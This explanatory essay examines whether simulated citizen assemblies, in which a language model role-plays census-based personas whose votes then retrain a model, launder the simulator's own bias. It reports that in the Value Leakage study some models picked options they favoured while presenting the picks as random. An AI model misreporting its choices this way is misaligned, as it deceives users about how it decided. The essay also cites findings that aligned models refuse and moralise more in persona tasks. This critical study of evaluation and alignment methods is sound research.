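# Using Language Models to Simulate the Public Whose Values Will Retrain Them

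## What is circular about asking a model to play the public?

A simulated citizen assembly is a procedure for setting the values of an AI system. A language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing, answers a list of questions many times, each time under instructions to respond as a different member of the public. The developer counts the answers as votes and then trains a model until its choices match the count. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the whole procedure in *Utility Engineering*, using citizen profiles from US census records. The appeal is mostly cost, because the developer doesn't have to survey the public on thousands of questions. But the simulated answers come from a model with its own leanings. If those leanings persist through the role-play, the developer trains a model on a model's opinions while presenting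 them as the public's.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), from the Meaning Alignment Institute, divides alignment into three parts: eliciting values from people, reconciling those values into a training target, and training the model. A simulated public, in which one language model answers in the role of many different people, replaces the people in the first part. The Institute's own method also uses a language model at that stage, but to interview people, who still supply the answers.

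The word "assembly" comes from citizens' assemblies, which usually have about 100 to 150 members. Organisers choose members by lot, with adjustments so that the group resembles the wider population. The lottery keeps organisers from picking people for their opinions. Over several weekends, members read briefing material, hear experts and campaigners, and discuss the question with the help of facilitators, then agree or vote on recommendations. The result shows what a cross-section of the public thinks after looking into a question, which can differ a good deal from what the same people would have told a pollster. If simulated citizens don't deliberate, the procedure is closer to an opinion poll than to an assembly.

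### Where a model's leaning comes from

Developers build a chatbot in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text by people with all kinds of views, and so learns how many different sorts of people write and argue. Alignment training then turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, collect judgments on which of two answers is better, and train the model to produce answers more like the preferred ones. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many of these judgments come from a very small pool of annotators, sometimes inside the developer's own organisation. Wider recruitment also produces skewed data. One volunteer effort drew more than 13,000 contributors in 35 languages, but half of the material was in English.

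In the persona selection model, a theory from Marks and colleagues summarised in *Story Imprinting* (2026), pretraining teaches a model to simulate many humans, fictional characters and other agents, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On that account, a chatbot answering as a farmer is the Assistant imitating a farmer. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) calls this second-order simulation, but offers it only as a possibility. Alignment training might simply make a model's output less varied, with no Assistant character between the model and the farmer.

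A model's default stance is how it answers when nobody has told it to play anyone. Mazeika and colleagues put 150 US policy proposals to a range of models and found most of the models close together politically, in line with earlier reports of a left lean. The default also shifts a little with the setting, so any measurement of it applies to one way of asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that adding the line "I'm an ordinary American answering a survey" before 30 highly partisan questions moved the models' answers slightly further from those of real Democrats. A line about being a student with civics homework made almost no difference.

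To have a model answer as someone other than the Assistant, researchers write a persona prompt, a short description of the person it should play. The example in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) begins, "You are a 45-year-old White man."

### Once round the circle

Take an invented case. A developer wants to settle how strongly an AI system should favour a world with a national carbon tax over a world without one. The model that will play the citizens, the simulator, picks the tax 80% of the time by default. The developer draws 100 profiles from census records, so that ages, incomes and regions come out about right, and turns each profile into a persona prompt. The simulator answers once per persona, and 62 of the hundred simulated citizens vote for the tax. Dividing votes by voters gives the target preference, the probability that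 the retrained model will have to reproduce:

$$\hat{p}(\text{tax} \succ \text{no tax}) = \frac{62}{100} = 0.62$$

Training then adjusts a model, either the simulator or another one, until it picks the tax with probability 0.62 without a persona. Once deployed, the retrained model is an obvious candidate for the simulator the next time the developer wants to simulate the public.

A model that simulates citizens may write their life stories as well as their answers, and its leaning can affect both. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) tested personas to which a model had added increasing amounts of subjective detail. As the detail grew, the personas tended to prefer an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one without green features, and they were more likely to choose *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Using census profiles keeps the model's leaning out of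 the citizens' descriptions, but it can still affect their answers.

Instructions may not keep a model's default preferences out of its answers either. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to break a tie for a user by choosing at random between two leisure activities. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activity for which they had stated a preference elsewhere, but mostly presented their picks as random.

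A bigger assembly doesn't help either, because counting votes cancels errors that point in different directions but not a bias that the simulated voters share. *General Decision Models* (2026) describes a simulation of the 2024 US presidential election with about 330,000 voters. When the simulated voters had only demographic descriptions, every state the simulation got wrong was one it gave to Harris but Trump had won, even though each state had thousands of voters.

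### Three things "circular" can mean

People who call the procedure circular may have any of three problems in mind, and a fix for one can leave the others alone.

The simulator's own leaning can enter the target preferences. If real support for the carbon tax is 50%, the simulated 62% overstates it by 12 points. This can fairly be called laundering of bias, because the simulator's leaning is presented as the public's. Using a simulator also shifts responsibility. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* observes that two approaches that use synthetic data for alignment shift critical decisions away from the people who contribute data and towards the model that judges and whoever prompts it.

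Suppose the developer tests the retrained model against more votes from the same simulated citizens whose votes it was trained on. A high score shows that the training worked, but the score would be just as high if real support for the tax were 20%. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) addresses the same problem in ordinary assistant training. A model judge voted 32 times on each pair of answers, and the researchers recorded how often it agreed with its own majority. They warn that this self-consistency does not show that a judge reflects human preferences. Two of the researchers also labelled 50 comparisons per task by hand to check a separate model that graded the final results. That check was small and the labellers had an interest in the outcome, but their labels did not come from a model. A simulated public can be checked in a similar way against held-out data, meaning real survey answers that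 were not used in the prompts or the training.

The retrained model can also become the next simulator. Similar closed loops already exist. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (2025), a model generates prompts for a range of personas, ranks its own responses to them as a stand-in for human preferences, and trains on the rankings. Whether a model's leaning grows or fades over repeated rounds has to be tested, and it depends in good part on how much of the leaning carries over in each round.

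A developer could use another company's model as the simulator, so that its own model isn't directly imitating itself. But models often err in the same direction. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared Gemini and GPT-5-mini with human respondents on 15 survey outcomes, and both models shifted the same way on 12 of them. Held-out survey data provides an independent test, but it only measures the error in the training target and doesn't reduce it.

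### Measuring how much gets through

How much of the leaning gets through is a number, provided that someone knows what real people think. Pass-through is the share of a model's own deviation from real opinion that reappears in the public it simulates. In the invented case, real support for the carbon tax is 50%, the model's default is 80% and the simulated assembly's figure is 62%. The deviation falls from 30 points to 12:

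$$\text{pass-through} = \frac{62 - 50}{80 - 50} = \frac{12}{30} = 0.4$$

A pass-through of zero means that none of the default survives. At 1.0, the assembly would have come out at 80%, and the census profiles and personas would have done nothing except make the default look like the public's view. Values outside that range are possible. An assembly at 44% would have a pass-through of −0.2, because the role-play would have overshot the public's figure by moving too far from the default.

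A single question can't carry much weight, though. The 12 points might have nothing to do with the default; perhaps the simulator just works from a crude idea of how farmers vote. Over many questions the two explanations come apart, because an inherited leaning should be large where the default is far from real opinion and small where the default happens to be right. For question $i$, let $h_i$ be the real share in favour, $m_i$ the model's default share and $s_i$ the simulated public's share. Then regress the assembly's errors on the model's own deviations:

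$$s_i - h_i = \beta\,(m_i - h_i) + u_i$$

The slope $\beta$ is pass-through, and the remainder $u_i$ is other error. Rearranging the equation gives $s_i = (1-\beta)\,h_i + \beta\,m_i + u_i$, so the simulated public is a blend of the real public and the model's default, plus mistakes that neither explains.

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) published the figures needed for this calculation. They took eight two-sided policy questions from Korean national surveys and had GPT-6-sol answer them under four prompts, which ranged from no persona to a full life story. They did not compute pass-through, but it can be calculated from the shares they report.

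| Prompt | Pass-through | Average gap from the survey (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 1.00 (by definition) | 41 |
| "You are a Korean citizen" | 0.92 | 39 |
| Sex, age, education and region | 0.40 | 30 |
| Full life story | 0.13 | 31 |

When the model is told only that it is a Korean citizen, its default opinions pass almost unchanged into its answers and are presented as the public's. Four demographic facts reduce this pass-through to 0.40 and a life story reduces it to 0.13, but the average gap from the survey is about the same in both cases. The life stories replaced one kind of error with another. On a housing question, the default was 49%, close to the survey's 53%, but the personas with life stories gave 98%. On climate technology, the default was 100% and the survey figure was 51%, but the same personas gave 12%.

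These slopes are rough because they come from eight questions and one model, and on six of the questions the default was within one percentage point of 0% or 100%. The real share also appears on both sides of the equation, which can produce a slope even where the default has no influence. This effect is small here, since a simulated public that split evenly on every question would give a slope of 0.03. It would be larger on questions where the model's defaults varied less than real opinion does.

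Some of the remainder comes from stereotyping and from a shortage of unusual answers. On Pew survey questions about economics, Grief-Albert and colleagues found that assistant models made the differences between groups about twice as large as they are among real respondents, while the same models before alignment training shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, 20.1% of human responses to a question about political interest were "Not at all interested", compared with 0.1% of the model's. These errors also come from the simulator, so a low pass-through shows that the assembly isn't repeating the default, but not that it is accurate.

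National totals can also hide errors. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) describe a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other favour an option. A model that swaps the two groups gets the total right, at 50%, but is wrong by 60 percentage points on each group. Pass-through on the totals would miss this, so a careful audit also calculates it for each group.

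Circularity, measured as pass-through, comes in degrees. In the Korean figures, with the same model and the same questions, pass-through ranged from 0.92 to 0.13 depending on how much the prompt told the model about the citizen. That range fits neither the critic's argument that the simulated public came out of the model and is therefore the model's opinion, nor the defender's reply that the model was playing somebody else. The degree depends on the combination of simulator, prompt and questions, so a developer who changes any of them has to measure again. Measuring requires answers from real people, and the surveys behind the eight Korean questions had 5,808 respondents between them.

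## What did the 2025 simulated citizen assembly experiment show?

The experiment by Mazeika and colleagues showed that fairly light training can move a small model's choices much closer to a set of vote shares, even on questions the model didn't see in training. It did not show whether those vote shares resembled American opinion, because a language model played the citizens and no Americans voted. The paper's main checks also depend on that same language model.

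### What the assembly was for

The assembly comes at the end of a longer study of whether language models have consistent preferences. The researchers collected 500 short descriptions of things that might happen, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. Each model had to answer "A" or "B" ten times for each order of a pair, because a model with no clear preference often picks the same letter whichever option it stands for.

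The researchers then looked for a single set of scores, called utilities, that would explain a model's choices. Each outcome $x$ gets an average score $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the model should pick $x$ over $y$ with probability $\Phi(z)$, where

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

Here $z$ is the gap between the two averages, scaled by how variable the scores are, and $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, turns it into a probability. Equal averages give 50%, and a wide gap gives close to 0% or 100%. Mazeika and colleagues report that scores fitted this way predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a program that answers at random. So GPT-4o's answers form a fairly consistent ranking, whether or not that ranking should be called its values.

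Parts of the ranking looked bad. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States. The researchers proposed replacing rankings like this with a better one from a citizens' assembly.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that the more capable two models were, the more closely their utilities matched, even when different companies had built them. They suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause, but they didn't test that. The similarity is one more reason to doubt that a rival company's model would make an independent simulator.

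But some of this convergence is harmless, such as when two models both prefer falling poverty to an asteroid strike. Less capable models also answer less consistently, so noise alone would make their utilities look different. And models may start from different assumptions about the world. For example, Mazeika and colleagues note that a model that believes cancer has already been cured might give a low score to news of a cure. They saw little distortion from this in practice, but they warn that utilities from different models aren't perfectly comparable.

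### Who sat in the assembly

The citizen profiles came from the 2023 American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's yearly household survey. Each profile listed age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state. The survey doesn't cover party affiliation, so the researchers made each citizen a Democrat or a Republican with equal probability.

That draw leaves out everyone who identifies with neither party. It also appears to ignore the rest of the profile, which would make a white rancher in Wyoming as likely to be labeled a Democrat as a Black teacher in Maryland. Party probably matters more than any of the seven census items on a question like a carbon tax, but it didn't come from data. The researchers' claim that real census profiles make the assembly demographically representative is fair only for those seven items.

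The prompt then told the simulator that a Democrat should "not assume far left ideologies" and a Republican should "not assume moderate ideologies". The first instruction moves Democrats towards the centre and the second moves Republicans away from it, so both shift the assembly to the right.

Mazeika and colleagues don't explain the asymmetry. A likely reason is that the simulator, by default, made its Democrats too left-wing and its Republicans too mild. If so, the researchers noticed the simulator's leaning in the citizens and corrected it by hand. But they had no survey answers to use as a target, so they couldn't know whether the two sentences corrected too little, too much or about the right amount. The resulting public depends partly on the simulator's leaning and partly on the researchers' idea of what Democrats and Republicans are like.

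Many of the outcomes in the study begin with "you": you receive $500,000, you become a fry cook at McDonald's, you spend three hours making an infographic. "You" means a person with an income and a spouse when a simulated citizen answers, but an AI system when the retrained model does. Even with a perfect record of how Americans feel about owning a horse, a developer wouldn't know how an AI system should feel about owning one. Outcomes such as a national carbon tax don't have this problem, because they mean the same thing whoever is answering.

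### From six votes to a trained model

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, played all the citizens. For each question, the researchers drew six profiles, and each simulated citizen voted once. An illustration in the paper labels this stage "Collect Preferences & Reach Consensus", but the written procedure includes no discussion between citizens and no step for reaching consensus.

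Each question paired two of 373 outcomes. The researchers used 12,746 of the 69,378 possible pairs, and the simulator cast about 76,000 votes on them. The researchers set aside 20% of the questions for testing and trained on the other 10,196.

The model they trained was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same company. Its main training objective was

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-p\log P_\theta(o_1 \mid q) - (1-p)\log P_\theta(o_2 \mid q)\right]$$

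Here $q$ is the question, $o_1$ and $o_2$ are the two answer letters, $p$ is the share of the six citizens who voted for $o_1$, and $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to a letter. The expectation is an average over the training questions. Each term penalises the model for giving an answer a low probability, in proportion to the votes that answer received.

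Suppose four of the six citizens vote for $o_1$, so that $p$ is 0.67. The loss is 0.69 if the model splits its probability evenly and 0.64 if it gives $o_1$ exactly 0.67. If it gives $o_1$ 0.95, the loss rises to 1.03, because only 0.05 is left for the answer that the other two citizens chose. Training therefore pushes the model to match the vote share rather than put nearly all its probability on the majority's answer.

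A model trained only on this could get worse at everything else. The researchers added a second objective to prevent that:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left\lVert h^{l}_{\theta}(x)-h^{l}_{\theta_0}(x)\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

As a model processes a text $x$, each of its $L$ layers produces a list of numbers, $h^l(x)$. The formula measures how far the retrained model's numbers have moved from those of the original model, whose parameters are $\theta_0$. The texts were ordinary instructions and answers, so the penalty discourages changes in how the model handles everyday requests. The researchers minimised the sum of the two losses over two passes through the training questions. They also froze the final layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into words. They say this combination preserved performance but give no scores for it.

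### What the results measure

Before training, the small model's choices agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of the test questions. Afterwards they agreed on 90.6%.

The starting figure is high, probably because many of the questions are easy. For example, hardly anyone, real or simulated, would choose the asteroid over the kayak. The 17.4-point gain is roughly 440 of the 2,550 test questions. Mazeika and colleagues don't report contested political questions separately, so it's unclear whether the gain came mostly from those or from questions about kayaks and cloud storage.

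The researchers split the data by question, so the test questions were new to the model, but the outcomes in them generally weren't. The average outcome appeared in about 55 training questions. A model that has learned roughly where a carbon tax and a gift of $10 stand in the assembly's ranking can answer a question that pairs them for the first time. This kind of generalisation is useful because a developer doesn't have to poll every pair, but it's much narrower than Mazeika and colleagues' claim in the abstract that the method "generalizes to new scenarios".

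The test labels came from the same simulated assembly as the training labels, so the score measures only how well the small model learned to reproduce the labels given by the large model's simulated citizens.

The experiment doesn't show whether retraining brought the small model closer to the public or took it further away. Suppose the simulated assembly picked the option that most real Americans prefer on 75% of the test questions. This figure is hypothetical, because nobody put the questions to real Americans. The retrained model agreed with the assembly 90.6% of the time, so it would match the real majority on between 66% and 84% of the questions, depending on where its disagreements fell. The original model agreed with the assembly 73.2% of the time, so it could have matched the real majority on between 48% and 98%. The published figures are therefore equally consistent with a large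 improvement and a large deterioration.

The researchers also asked the model open questions, such as which painting in a Boston museum it would save from a fire if it could save only one. They measured how often its answer was the option with the highest utility in its own forced-choice ranking, a share they call utility maximization. It exceeds 60% in the largest models they tested. In the small model, it was 36.6% before retraining and 30.0% after.

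Mazeika and colleagues describe this as "mostly preserved". The figure fell by nearly a fifth, and they don't say how many questions they used, so the fall could be real or just noise. Either way, on 70% of the open questions the retrained model named something other than its own top-ranked option. The measure also compares the model only with itself, so it doesn't show whether the free-form answers moved towards the assembly's preferences, which a developer would most want to know before deploying the model.

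### How noisy is a vote of six?

Suppose 60% of the simulator's whole population of citizens would vote for some option. (This is support among simulated citizens, so the problem here is separate from whether they resemble real ones.) Six random citizens can easily give the wrong impression. The chance of exactly $k$ votes in favour is

$$P(k) = \binom{6}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{6-k}$$

The probabilities of zero, one or two votes add up to 0.179, so about 18% of the time, most of the six vote against the option that most simulated citizens prefer. They tie three-three about 28% of the time (a probability of 0.276). Most of the six vote for the preferred option only 54% of the time.

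Ties are therefore common on close questions, and neither version of the paper gives a rule for them. The researchers might have chosen at random, dropped the question or always favoured the same option, and the choice affects how to interpret the 90.6%. Their public code may show which they did. The last two columns below show the score of an ideal model that knows the simulated population perfectly and always picks the more popular option.

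| Support among simulated citizens | Majority of six right | Tie | Majority wrong | Ideal score, ties by coin toss | Ideal score, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 28% | 18% | 68% | 75% |
| 70% | 74% | 19% | 7% | 84% | 91% |
| 80% | 90% | 8% | 2% | 94% | 98% |
| 90% | 98% | 1% | under 1% | 99% | over 99% |

If a coin toss settled the ties, even the ideal model couldn't average 90.6% unless the simulated citizens' votes were lopsided on most questions, with majorities typically well above 70%. Either easy questions or simulated citizens who are too much alike would produce such majorities. It is reasonable to suspect the second, because other simulations have produced too few unusual answers. The distribution of votes, especially on the political questions, would help distinguish between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report it.

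The noise does less harm in training than in testing. A target based on six votes has a standard error of 20 percentage points when support is 60%, which is very imprecise for any one question. But each outcome appears in about 55 training questions, so about 330 votes help determine its place in the ranking, and many of the random errors cancel out.

Assigning party at random adds some noise, which the researchers could easily have avoided by seating three citizens from each party every time. On a question that splits perfectly along party lines, the six votes depend only on how many Democrats were drawn. The votes are unanimous on about one in 32 such questions, even though the simulated population is evenly split.

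The order of the options is a less obvious source of error. When the researchers measured models' own preferences, they asked every question in both orders, because when undecided, GPT-4o tends to choose "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to choose "B". Their description of the assembly doesn't mention swapping the order. If they didn't swap it, a simulator with no real preference could have produced six identical votes for whichever option came first. The small model could then have learned to favor "A" too, which would have raised its test score.

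### Who drew the political map?

The claim that retraining reduced political bias comes from a map. The researchers added more than 30 political figures and party averages to their comparison of models on 150 US policy proposals. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which a set of profiles differ most. In the version of the map that Mazeika and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, the main direction runs from the political left to the political right and accounts for 74.0% of the variation. The retrained model sits apart from the cluster formed by most of the other models.

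Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct simulated the politicians on the map as well as the citizens. The politicians' prompts began with a line such as "You are Joe Biden." The training target and the scale for judging the result therefore came from the same model.

The same bias could affect both uses and go unnoticed. Suppose the 70B model portrays Republicans as milder than they are. Its Republican citizens would vote too mildly, and training would leave the small model somewhat to the left of the real midpoint between the parties. Its simulated Trump and DeSantis would also be too mild, which would shift the midpoint of the map by a similar amount, so the retrained model would look balanced. The instruction that Republicans shouldn't be moderate might make the citizens' errors differ from the politicians', since the researchers' example of a politician prompt doesn't contain it, but the size of both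 errors would still be unknown.

Mazeika and colleagues warn that the 70B model's knowledge ends in December 2023, so its simulated politicians may be out of date. They don't report comparing any simulated politician with a voting record. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlate at 0.98. The two are close allies, so that may be accurate, or the model may be simulating one generic left-wing politician under both names.

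The assembly was also almost certain to land near the middle, because it was designed to be half Democrat and half Republican, with a prompt that restrained one side and sharpened the other. Training a model on its votes should move the model away from a left-leaning cluster, and the map is decent evidence that this happened. But a model in the middle of the map doesn't necessarily reflect public opinion. If 70% of Americans support a proposal, a model that reflects them should favour it 70% of the time, even if that looks partisan on a map of politicians.

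The map may be the best evidence of wider generalisation, because a change on policy proposals that never appeared in training would be stronger evidence than a change on new pairs of training outcomes. The researchers don't say how much the 150 proposals overlap with the 373 training outcomes, but some overlap in subject matter is likely because their general examples include a national carbon tax.

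### What the researchers claim

In the February 2025 version, Mazeika and colleagues describe citizens' assemblies as a robust blueprint for a model's utilities because assemblies are meant to produce balanced and ethically informed consensus. They conclude that an assembly is "a promising choice for mitigating bias". Whatever merits real assemblies have come from selecting real people by lot and having them learn and argue. The experiment did neither, so its results aren't evidence for or against real assemblies.

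An illustration shows a model that values one American life as much as five Norwegian lives, then values American and Norwegian lives equally after retraining. The reported results don't include any exchange rates for the retrained model, so the illustration shows what retraining was meant to achieve.

The NeurIPS version keeps the same method and numbers but describes them more carefully. In a new section on limitations, Mazeika and colleagues write that their political and assembly experiments use language models "as stand-ins for human participants" and are proofs of concept rather than production-ready tools. They also acknowledge demographic and cultural limitations in the assembly. These caveats describe the work fairly, but they are in the appendices, and the abstract still refers to aligning utilities with "a citizen assembly" without mentioning that a language model simulated it.

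The distinction between a simulated assembly and a real one was already getting lost when the paper came out. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit where much of the research team works, wrote in its *AI Safety Newsletter #48* that the researchers had used the preferences of a citizen assembly, "a representative group of individuals". It added that the change had improved alignment with broadly accepted social values. But the assembly was simulated, and the experiment didn't measure broadly accepted values. A reader of the newsletter would reasonably conclude that somebody had asked the public, though the Center probably didn't mean to mislead anyone, since the paper openly says the assembly was simulated.

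The experiment showed that a developer can train an 8-billion-parameter model on vote shares for about 10,000 questions and get a model that reproduces the majority's choice on most new pairings. The loss function doesn't depend on where the shares come from, so a developer could instead use the results of a real survey or the preferences of one company's executives. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same techniques could be used to instil harmful values.

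### What a test with real people would have needed

The experiment lacked a sample of real answers to some of the test questions, which needn't have been huge. Anthropic once asked members of the public to propose and vote on principles for an AI model, and they cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 each. A test of the simulated assembly could have used 100 real votes on each of 300 questions, or 30,000 votes, which would take about 880 people at the same rate. The standard error for each question would be up to 5 percentage points, which is rough for a single question but good enough for a comparison across all 300.

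Most of those 300 questions should be about contested policy, with the easy ones reported separately so that they don't inflate the average. None should mean something different to a person than to an AI system. The respondents should include people who identify with neither party.

With these answers, the researchers could have computed pass-through. They already had the simulated votes and could get the 70B model's own answers by running it without a persona, so they lacked only the real shares. They could also have compared the original and retrained small models directly with the real shares to find out whether retraining had helped. For the political map, they could have replaced the simulated politicians with real Democratic and Republican respondents' answers to the same 150 proposals.

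The researchers could have run two further checks without human participants. They could have rerun the assembly without the two sentences about party, to see how much of the political shift came from their wording. They could also have trained a second copy of the small model on answers the 70B model gave without the census profiles. If that copy agreed with the assembly nearly as often as the first one did, the profiles would have added very little to what the 70B model already preferred.

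## Does a simulated citizen speak for the citizen or for the model?

A simulated citizen usually speaks for both the citizen and the model. Its answer depends on what the model has learned about people like that citizen, and on how much of that knowledge the model uses in the role-play. A model with alignment training can often state fairly accurately how a group divides on a question, yet give almost the same answer every time it plays a member of that group.

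Suppose 45% of farmers support the carbon tax. A developer could ask the model what share of farmers support it, or ask the model a hundred times to vote as a farmer and count the votes. The model might answer the direct question with 48% and still vote the same way in all hundred role-plays. If it always votes against the tax, it has exaggerated the farmers' majority view. If it always votes for the tax because that is its default, the default has replaced the farmers' views. The model "knows" what farmers think only in the sense that it can state the figure, which it can do whatever its default is.

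### Who is missing from the training text

Most pretraining text comes from the internet, and developers need so much of it that they curate it only lightly. People who write little online contribute little to it, but others may write about them often, and then the model learns how other people describe them. For example, the text could easily contain thousands of articles about rural churchgoers and very little written by them.

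*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine early models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with American survey respondents on 1,498 questions. Models with only pretraining came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, and to Protestants and Catholics. All nine models were a poor match for people aged 65 and over, widowed people and frequent churchgoers. Some of the nine had no alignment training, so it can't be the only cause of the mismatch. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the pretrained models resembled each other because they had learned from similar pools of internet writers, but they didn't measure how much text each group had written.

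The match with lower-income moderates may also mean less than it seems. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found that the order and labels of the options largely determined 43 models' survey answers. When they shuffled the order, the answers moved towards an even split across the options. A model that answers almost at random will most resemble whichever group's answers are most evenly split, even if it has learned nothing about that group.

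There is less evidence on countries. *SocioBench* (2025) tested models on more than 480,000 survey records from over 30 countries. The models predicted individuals' answers correctly only 30–40% of the time, and the paper lists a shortage of data on individuals as one limitation. But people of the same age, job and religion often disagree, so even a model that predicted the spread of answers in every group perfectly would get many individuals wrong.

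Pretraining text also spans many years. Grief-Albert and colleagues note that their survey answers date from 2019, while their models were trained on text from as late as 2024 or 2025. Nobody knows which year's public such a model simulates.

### What raters and refusals add

Alignment training brings in a second, much smaller group of people, the raters. OpenAI reported that its raters at the time were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody aged 65 or over. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's aligned models were closest to liberal, well-educated and high-income Americans, which fits that group of raters.

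Their detailed scores measure the match between a model and a group from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical distributions of answers. OpenAI's pretrained model davinci scored 0.772 with very conservative Americans and 0.774 with liberals. The later, aligned text-davinci-003 scored 0.661 and 0.721, so it matched both groups less well, but its score fell about twice as much with the very conservative. Income shows the same pattern, with a drop of 0.109 for people earning under $30,000 and 0.069 for those earning $100,000 or more. The aligned model therefore moved away from every group, including liberals, though it moved least from them.

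The nine models also differed in their data and training strategies, so this isn't a clean before-and-after test. AI21's aligned model had roughly the same profile as its pretrained ones, which shows that a shift like OpenAI's isn't inevitable. Because OpenAI doesn't disclose the data or the raters behind its commercial systems, nobody outside the company can trace the shift to particular people.

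Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner comparison in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, using pretrained and aligned versions of six open models from Google, Meta and Mistral AI. One of the six, Llama 3 70B, is an earlier model from the same family as the one Mazeika and colleagues used to simulate citizens.

In the first of two studies, each prompt gave the model an identity and an attitude toward a group, such as a Christian who dislikes atheists, and asked for that person's opinion of the group. The 450 combinations produced 5,400 answers. GPT-4o classified the answers, and it agreed with three human coders about as well as they agreed with each other.

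The pretrained models refused about 2% of the time, and the aligned models up to ten times as often. Given the same prompt, the aligned models moralised in about 40% of their answers, compared with 1% for the pretrained ones. Two-thirds of the aligned models' answers also contained remarks from the viewpoint of an AI assistant. An instruction not to editorialise or respond as an assistant cut that share to just under a quarter, but refusals became more common.

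Even with that instruction, the aligned models expressed hostile opinions too rarely. A third of the prompts specified dislike, and about a third of the pretrained models' answers were negative, compared with 9% of the aligned models'. The aligned models' answers also matched the stated attitude nearly 20 percentage points less often, and most of that gap came from personas who disliked somebody. When the identities were political parties, however, alignment training barely changed how often the model gave an opinion or matched the stated attitude.

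Refusals can bias an assembly if the developer drops them. Suppose 60 of a hundred simulated citizens favour a proposal and 40 oppose it, but the model refuses to answer for eight of the opponents. Support among the remaining 92 is 65%. The developer can catch this by counting refusals separately for each group. Forcing the model to pick a letter, as Mazeika and colleagues did, probably prevents most refusals. Santurkar and colleagues saw refusal rates as low as 1–2% on multiple-choice questions. But a forced choice can hide the problem, because a model that would otherwise have refused still has to pick an option.

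In their second study, Lyman and colleagues had the models play 1,322 real survey respondents, who had each given four words to describe each party's supporters. The respondents used negative and extreme words more often for Republicans than for Democrats, and so did the pretrained models. Alignment training greatly reduced that difference, which made the models look fairer but less like the public. It brought the models closer to people on some other measures, such as how often they mentioned social groups. GPT-4o also tried to guess each writer's party from the words. For all but one of the models compared, alignment brought GPT-4o's success rate closer to its rate for real respondents.

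In this study, alignment training made the simulated citizens more polite and more even-handed than the people they were playing. It didn't simply push them all to the left, so a developer who looked only for a left-wing lean would miss these changes.

### Why the answers narrow to one

Developers noticed early that alignment training can produce repetitive answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes models that gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The researchers attributed this to too much training for harmlessness and partly fixed it by using more examples that rewarded helpfulness.

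The mathematics of this kind of training explains some of the narrowing. A separate model learns from the raters' judgments to give each answer $y$ a reward $r(y)$. Training then raises the reward while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model near its starting point, $\pi_0$. The ideal result is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a pretrained model gives two answers 60% and 40% of the time, and the reward for the first is higher by $2\beta$. Training raises the first answer's odds from 1.5 to about 11, so the model gives it 92% of the time. If the second answer had the same advantage, its share would rise from 40% to 83%. The raters' preference therefore decides which answer becomes dominant, and the original split mostly disappears. This training targets the assistant's own replies, but the same parameters produce the role-play.

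Training on example answers seems to be enough to cause the problem, even without reward. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to choose between options with stated probabilities, 200 times each, and measured the share of answers that would have to change to match the stated split. Across five tasks, this share was 19–20% for three pretrained models. For the aligned versions, it was 34% for Llama, 45% for Mistral and 54% for Qwen. Mistral's developers describe training the aligned version on example answers, with no reinforcement learning from human feedback.

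Jang, Kim and Lee also followed the OLMo-2 models through each stage of training. The error rose from 24% after pretraining to 32% after training on example answers, 41% after training on preferences and 44% after reinforcement learning. Additional training alone doesn't explain the rise, because a Qwen model with extra pretraining on code did no worse than the original.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, can do little to restore variety. Temperature divides the gap between the log-probabilities of two answers. On some tasks, Jang, Kim and Lee found a gap of 14 in GPT-4o, or odds of about 1.2 million to one. The highest temperature OpenAI allows is 2, which cuts the odds to about 1,100 to one. A 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 16.5.

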